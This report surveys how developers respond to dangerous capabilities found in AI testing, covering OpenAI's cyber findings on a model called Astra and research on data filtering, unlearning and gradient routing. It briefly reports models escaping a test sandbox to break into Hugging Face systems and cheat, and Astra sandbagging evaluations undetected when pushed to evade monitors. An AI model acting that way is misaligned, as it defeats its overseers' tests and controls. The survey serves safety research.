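# Mitigation Options for Dangerous AI Capabilities Found in Testing

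## What does testing find, and what can a developer do about it?

Developers test AI models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused the model or if the model acted without authorisation. Examples include writing working exploits (code that uses a software flaw to take control of someone else's computer) and helping a person make a pathogen. When a test finds such an ability, the developer can try to remove it from the model, block requests for it, switch off functions, limit usage, restrict the ability to vetted users, or decide not to release the model at all. Each of these steps is a mitigation, and the risk that remains after mitigation is the residual risk.

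### Models, weights and access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training and don't program the model's abilities by hand, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it.

Customers usually use the strongest models through an app or an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer sees the traffic, can put filters around the model, and can change or withdraw it at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, leave out the filters, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer cannot recall the copies, so most mitigations work only while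 the developer keeps the weights private.

Many dangerous capabilities are also dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used to protect or to harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of training data on biological sequences and pathogens, which lets a model help with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Similarly, a model that can find a flaw in a program can help someone repair it or break in. Developers therefore rarely want simply to remove a hazardous ability.

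### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation gives a model tasks that stand in for steps towards a severe harm, and measures how far the model gets. Some evaluations are exam questions about laboratory work, and others are automated hacking exercises or long trials supervised by experts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, combines automated tests with slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse the model. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have become dangerous. A group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

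The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance by the developer, that makes stronger protections mandatory. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new route without ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

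A high test score does not by itself show that a model would enable harm. The think tank CSIS defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on what the user already has. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites two contrasting results from biology. Nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Such trials are rare and expensive, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and without more of them it is unclear whether the usual evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

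Models can also cause harm without a malicious user. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

### Why a test cannot prove an ability absent

A working exploit shows that a model can write one, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompt, tools and time it was given. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, cites the testing organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools often succeed when testers supply them. The audit concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing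 configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited them.

An outsider may also get more out of a model than its developer did in testing. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because third parties may have better software around the model, more computing power or different intuitions about its strengths. OpenAI views its own tests the same way, and tries to narrow the gap by testing with the best available supporting software and with versions of the model that almost never refuse.

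Safety training can hide an ability from testers by making a model refuse questions it could answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that textbooks rarely include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The adjusted score is deliberately generous, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. But it is above the expert baseline, so the raw score alone would be falsely reassuring. For its tests of the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also ran "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse, and found none above its indicative thresholds.

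A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in trials where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without detection. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Behaviour alone then cannot establish an upper limit on what the model can do, unless it cooperates. The proof does not show that any particular model is concealing anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but are not evidence of a hidden capability.

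*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A developer whose model scores close to a threshold has to decide what to do without being able to show whether the model has the capability.

### OpenAI's finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. Because of this doubt, it tightened security and paused some internal work with the model. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the protections, then released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

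OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

- The model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human stepping in. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one with strong layers of defence.
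- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is the most striking number in the evidence, but probably the least informative. The benchmark consists of 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. According to *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no sample attack. The benchmark measures the model's progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and gaining control over parts of its memory, to running arbitrary code. Automatic checks confirm each step, without an AI judge.

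In tests Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, the eight publicly available models could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes. Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ran arbitrary code, and it did so on just one of the 41 bugs, using OpenAI's own command-line tool. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran arbitrary code on 18. Four months later, Astra did so on all 41, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran the benchmark on its own infrastructure and gave full credit for a bug if any one of five attempts succeeded.

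OpenAI suspects that the perfect score is inflated. The bugs are public, and descriptions of them may have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given, then recalled a different published V8 bug, sketched an attack based on it, and used that to run its code. This would still be useful to an attacker, but it isn't what the benchmark was meant to measure.

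So OpenAI built a newer set from 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to OpenAI's launch figures as reproduced by the security site Penligent. Astra led Sol on both sets, but both models did far worse on the new one than on the public benchmark, where Sol had reached 78.5%. The drop may reflect contamination in the old set, harder bugs in the new one, or both. During these runs, Astra also found two zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities), although its task was to exploit known bugs. It used them in an exploit chain, a series of flaws that an attacker combines to get further than any one of them would allow. Finding unknown bugs bears more directly on the threshold than either model's score on the new set.

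The strongest evidence comes from trials where OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on widely used software. Astra was given a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the search.

- Against a hardened browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and after 29 hours had an exploit chain that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web content away from the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
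- Against a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full administrative control within 12 hours, again through flaws that nobody had reported.

These trials closely match the first condition in that the flaws were new, the targets were hardened and no human guided the work. They match its requirement of "many" systems less well, since OpenAI has described results for one browser and one operating system. OpenAI drew on its wider set of tests to judge that the ability extends to many critical systems. In one of these tests, which used 22 software components resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10, using zero-days for nearly all of them, while Sol broke one.

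An outside test gives some reason for caution about that extrapolation. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, and that Astra found zero-days in a widely deployed database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device. In the browser case, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that Astra escaped in OpenAI's trial. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty class.

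The two findings can both be right. An evaluation gives only a lower bound on capability, so a failure in Irregular's tests does not cancel a success in OpenAI's, and a working attack on the official release of a hardened browser is strong evidence. Irregular's result does suggest that such successes were not yet routine across hardened systems in September 2026. It remains unclear whether Astra is well above the Critical threshold or only just at it. OpenAI chose to treat it as over the threshold, which is safer than mistakenly treating it as below.

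OpenAI notes that its benchmark results reflect Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a level of access meant for defensive security work, and not the default configuration. Most mitigations limit what an ordinary customer can get the model to do, which is different from what the model is capable of doing.

### Where a developer can act

The most fundamental option is capability removal, which means changing a model's training or weights so that it can no longer do the hazardous thing. For example, a developer can leave certain material out of the training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it.

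A developer can instead act on requests and answers. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests that it could fulfil. Classifiers are separate programs that label requests, answers or the model's internal activity as harmful or harmless. When a classifier flags something as harmful, the system can block the exchange or use a fallback, passing the request to a weaker model. Refusal training changes the model's weights but, like classifiers, it leaves the ability in place. People usually get around either defence with a jailbreak, an input designed to get help from the model that its developer meant to block.

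Much of a model's danger comes from its features. A model that can browse the web, run code and call other programs can carry out an attack that a text-only model could only describe. The developer can switch off these tools, reduce the amount of text the model can take in at once, or stop customers from fine-tuning it. The developer can also limit how much customers use the model and what they use it for, for example by capping requests per hour or offering an API that accepts only certain kinds of job.

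A developer can also restrict who uses the model. It can ban known offenders, or run a trusted access programme that gives vetted users abilities blocked for everyone else. Finally, the developer can hold a model back, release it in stages, or withdraw it.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed an earlier, widely applicable scheme that sorts much the same tools differently, into five categories. The scheme borrows from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents.

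| Category in O'Brien and colleagues | One example | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking a person or group with a record of misuse | Who may use the model |
| Access frequency limits | A hard cap on prompts in a given period | Amount of use |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering out answers that look like malware or viral genomes | Requests and answers |
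| Use case restrictions | Forbidding high-stakes applications | Form of use |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market | Release |

O'Brien and colleagues intended developers to combine these restrictions. A company might, for instance, let outside auditors fine-tune a model but deny that function to everyone else. The scheme is limited to problems discovered after release, when customers have already built products on the model and a sudden shutdown can break them. A developer that finds the problem in testing has more options, because it can still retrain the model or delay its release, and nobody depends on it yet. The scheme also excludes open-weight models, for which O'Brien and colleagues consider the restrictions largely unenforceable.

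Their third category, the loosest, includes output filters, shorter context windows and attempts to remove the ability itself. Grouping these makes sense for a team in the middle of an incident, since any of them may stop the immediate harm. It is less helpful to a developer deciding what to do about a test result, because the tools fail in quite different ways.

### Unable, or prevented

O'Brien and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people prefer, among the ways to remove a dangerous capability. They acknowledge in a footnote that the method steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the ability behind them. They add that it may still be reasonable to count this as removal to the extent that users can no longer access the ability.

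A model that refuses to write an exploit and a model that cannot write one can look identical to a customer, but the first may start to help if someone finds a jailbreak or the weights leak. The Frontier Model Forum reports that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact, and that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the training. For an open-weight release, refusals and filters therefore offer little protection against anyone willing to do that fine-tuning, and what the model is unable to do matters far more. Even an inability may not last, since the Forum warns that people can put the missing knowledge back through fine-tuning or by including it in the prompt.

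One advantage of prevention is that a developer can lift it selectively. OpenAI can offer Astra's full cybersecurity skills to people who repair software because those skills are still in the weights. If it had removed them, those defenders would have lost them too. Removal is also hard to verify, because a model that has lost the ability to write exploits may give the same answers in testing as one that has only learned to withhold it.

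## Can the capability be taken out of the model?

Further training can reveal whether a capability has been removed from a model or only suppressed. A little fine-tuning on hazardous material brings back knowledge that is still in the weights, while a model that never acquired the knowledge has to learn it from scratch. Researchers therefore judge removal largely by relearning tests, which measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the original score.

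A developer can try to remove a capability in four main ways. It can filter hazardous text out of the training data, leave out training on hazardous tasks, or try to make a finished model unlearn hazardous knowledge. It can also steer that knowledge into a small part of the network during training and then delete that part. In experiments, filtering and deletion have generally withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning. But most of the experiments used small models, and for two models trained on filtered data, researchers put the computing cost of undoing the removal at less than $100.

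### Measuring what is gone

Publishing tests of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so most studies use a stand-in. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used one, a set of multiple-choice questions called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). According to the unlearning paper *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the set has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need, such as which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

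The biology questions have four options, so random guessing should score 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtered training data, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The study made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and scores the model on how probable it finds each answer, without showing it the options together. Both versions still measure factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

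Many models in this research are too small to answer such questions, so researchers instead measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts a piece of text. If removal has worked, loss rises on text about the hazardous subject and stays the same on other text.

### Filtering the training data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Filtering takes hazardous documents out of that collection before training starts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter worked in three steps:

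1. Another language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats.
2. A simple text search checked every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two went straight into the training data, which settled about 92% of them.
3. A classifier assessed the remaining documents and discarded those it scored as hazardous.

A strict version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage only, where it discarded about 5% of the data. All the models trained on the same number of tokens. Even when the team used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

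| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the model could not compare the answer options, filtering reduced its score to roughly the level of guessing. In the multiple-choice version, the score fell by eight or nine points but stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering hardly reduced the model's general ability. The result covers only a weak model with a modest amount of knowledge to keep out, because the team stopped training the unfiltered model once it could answer half of the public WMDP biology questions.

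The filtered models resisted relearning the excluded subjects for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about them, whereas existing safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

Discarding whole documents can lose useful text, since an article may contain only one hazardous passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In the most thorough variant, the researchers replaced these tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to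 predict them.

Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and showed no visible loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models, although the largest model tested, at 1.8 billion weights, was still small.

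Filtering might leave a model too ignorant of a subject to recognise a dangerous question about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Token filtering, at least, seems compatible with later refusal training.

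Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has studied filtering actual weapons knowledge out of pretraining data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 post by Chen and colleagues on the company's alignment blog as evidence that filtering is highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several other large developers have also mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) reports that none of them had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

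The hardest practical problem is labelling. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering at that setting removes a lot of harmless science, but a less strict setting lets more hazardous text through, and larger models may need less of that text to learn from.

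### Making a finished model unlearn

A developer that discovers the ability after pretraining can use filtering only if it is willing to pretrain the model again. Unlearning is much cheaper because it changes the weights of the finished model. A standard method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark.

RMU works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes while processing text. The developer needs a sample of hazardous text, a sample of ordinary text and a frozen copy of the original model. Fine-tuning then pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction, and keeps those for ordinary text close to the original ones. The loss to minimise is:

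L = mean over hazardous text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × mean over ordinary text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer of the model being modified, and h₀(x) for those at the same layer of the frozen copy. The vector u is random but fixed, and c sets its length. The number α sets how much weight the training gives to preserving ordinary abilities. Once the first term is small, hazardous text produces noise at that layer, so the later layers receive little usable information.

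Circuit breaking, a related method, changes a model's activations on hazardous text so that they point at right angles to their original direction. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model and compared the result with their filtered models. The two methods performed about equally well in ordinary tests. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice, filtering did slightly better on questions where the model could not compare the options, and both had similarly minor effects on general ability. They differed under fine-tuning, where circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the new training text was Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore restore the hazardous knowledge without meaning to.

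Shilov and colleagues compared RMU with filtering on models with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They tried to remove knowledge of biology, then measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring loss on biology articles back to the level of an untouched model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
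| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |

Other comparisons also favour filtering, though by varying margins. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, but document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The claim in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering is more than ten times as durable as earlier safeguards may therefore not hold for other filters, subjects and measures. Roland and colleagues tested a third unlearning method, MaxEnt, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. On a model with 800 million weights, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the hazardous subject reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

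A likely reason is that unlearning is a form of fine-tuning and shares the weakness of other safety training. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities.

Unlearning research also provides little evidence about large commercial models. *Distinguishable Deletion* still tests on WMDP's standard test model, Zephyr-7B, which dates from 2023 and has about seven billion weights.

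### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Gradient routing is meant to be as durable as filtering while leaving developers the option of keeping the ability. In normal training, each batch of text produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights, and any weight may change. In gradient routing, the developer restricts which weights can change in response to hazardous text, so that the knowledge collects in a known part of the model.

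Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking. For their Wikipedia model they reserved a small share of each layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other internal units. Training then depended on the label of the text:

- For biology text, the training program computed all the changes but applied only those to the reserved weights.
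- For some of the other text, it switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- For the remaining text, which had no firm label, it trained the whole network as usual.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Restoring the biology knowledge then took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after the stricter kind of filtering. General knowledge fell slightly, as if the model had been trained with about 5% less computing power.

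The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a model of 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

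Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the network, one per subject. The output of such a layer is a sum:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the large general-purpose core, which is always on (m₁ = 1). Each of the other terms is a module for one subject, which the developer turns on or off by setting its m to 1 or 0. The modules in the main experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. When the model trained on virology text, the virology module always learned from it, but the core did so only half the time.

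Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a subject only as well as a standard model did after 60% of its training. In a model with 800 million weights and fully labeled training data, GRAM roughly matched filtering in both what it kept and what it removed. When the researchers withheld half the labels, GRAM reduced the ratio on removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering reduced it only to 0.85.

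The ratio of 0.60 may understate how well the removal worked. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models much of the skill at predicting, say, virology text is general command of language, which the core is supposed to keep. Consistent with this, the gap between models with and without the knowledge widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. However, they ran only one trial at each of the two largest sizes, and they measured loss instead of performance on hazardous tasks.

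GRAM would suit a developer that wants to offer the full ability to some customers, because one training run yields versions with and without each subject. Training five separately filtered models took five times as much computation. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that building GRAM into a commercial system would take significant effort, and they do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

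The largest gradient-routing experiments so far used models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). Because these experiments added removable parts after pretraining and targeted unwanted behaviour, they do not show that hazardous knowledge can be confined as a model of that size first learns it.

### Leaving out hazardous tasks: Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

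After pretraining, developers train models further on tasks such as fixing bugs in software. Training on hacking exercises would presumably make a model better at hacking, so a developer can leave them out. The developer does not have to sort documents or change the network to do this. But the model keeps what it learned in pretraining, and it can still apply to hacking the general programming skills it learns from other tasks.

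Anthropic has said the most about using this approach on commercial models. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement does not explain the method or give a measured effect. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but also less capable overall, so the comparison does not show whether the experiment worked.

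Opus 5, released in July 2026, offers better evidence. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training either this model or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. The Opus 5 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the two with Mythos 5, a more capable cyber model that was not on general release. Anthropic switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models could do, not what customers could get from them.

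| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

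The OSS-Fuzz test best separates finding flaws from exploiting them. The model gets up-to-date open-source software and no hints, and must find a flaw and then turn it into an attack. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine, and the test leaves out the sandbox and some of the real browser's other defences. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks on simulated networks.

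Opus 5 was almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, which Anthropic presents as evidence that Opus 5 does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reassuring. Neither Opus model was trained on cyber tasks, yet complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5, and the success rate on Firefox rose from about 9% to 52%. Anthropic attributes these gains to general improvement. It also attributes Sonnet 5's cyber skill to general ability, but that model produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Leaving out targeted training therefore did not hold hacking skill at any particular level.

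Omitting the training may still have made a difference. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests, so its weakness at exploitation is probably not due only to lower overall ability. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, which any good coding model has to learn, but using the flaw to take control of a computer is a more specialised skill that a model may need to practise. No one can say how much of the gap came from omitting the training without testing a version of Opus 5 that received it but is otherwise identical.

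The gap in exploitation also matters less when the target network is poorly protected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated network attacks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. In one simulation of a company network, it completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. In a version with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. These networks had no human defenders, and they had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker had less need to write difficult new exploits. Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 remains behind on offensive cybersecurity holds for writing exploits, but much less clearly for breaking into poorly protected networks.

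Anthropic released Opus 5 with classifiers that block exploit writing, rather than relying on omitted training alone. Its later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reports, so the gap between the two model families did not close.

Removal looks more promising for biology than for hacking. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. Facts about dangerous viruses fit that description fairly well. Hacking draws on an understanding of software that developers want their models to have. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no way to cleanly separate a harmful ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

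### Why removal matters most for open-weight models

Removal matters most for open-weight models because the developer cannot enforce any controls after release. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to consider what the model could do after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in which the goal is to find a hidden piece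 of text.

The modified model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach High even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also checked whether the release would add much to what was already available, and found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Both findings contributed to the decision to release.

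This is much stronger evidence than a test of the unmodified model, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But like any capability test, it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Basing decisions on the comparison with other open models also has a weakness, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could all pass and together increase risk by a large amount.

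Researchers have since used worst-case fine-tuning to test filtering too. Specialised biology models suit this test because developers typically release their weights and often rely on filtering as the safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) examined how well such exclusions work. They trained versions of ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion weights. ESM-2 learns patterns in protein sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text.

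One test measured how well a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect ranking. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation on 31 viral datasets by 0.124 and barely changed its performance on other proteins. For comparison, increasing the unfiltered model from the smallest size to the largest raised its correlation on the viral datasets by 0.196.

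The average hides large differences between virus families. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. It fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that filtering had worked for influenza.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored the lost performance. The model with 3 billion weights was the most expensive to fine-tune, taking 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost at $47 to $79. They also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, despite its 10,000 steps.

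O'Brien, Casper and colleagues concede that computing time is not much of an obstacle, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They have more hope that good material will be hard to find. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous documents might be even harder. This argument is reasonable for scarce or secret knowledge but weak for protein models, because the excluded sequences came from a standard research database.

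Evidence is mixed on whether a removed capability is harder to restore in larger models. In the protein experiments, larger models needed more training to recover it, even as a share of their original training, but Rathi and Radford found that their larger language models needed a smaller share. Either amount is tiny compared with training a large model from scratch, so filtering an open-weight model's training data mainly deters people who lack the data, skill or persistence to fine-tune it.

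### What removal cannot stop

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use missing knowledge when it is supplied in the prompt. They used 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer well on their own, but they performed well when the prompt included the relevant summary, as the unfiltered model did. A model with a search tool could find such a text itself.

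How much this matters depends on what the attacker is missing. If the information is easy to find, the model adds little, because the attacker could look it up without one. The danger is greater when the attacker has a document but cannot understand or apply it, because explaining difficult texts is a general skill that filtering leaves intact.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail questions even when the prompt contained the answer, which filtering alone could not do. Filtering also made the models more resistant to fine-tuning. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt. The team also tried training models on biology papers in which hazardous facts had been replaced with false ones. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect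 that the corrupted papers taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well.

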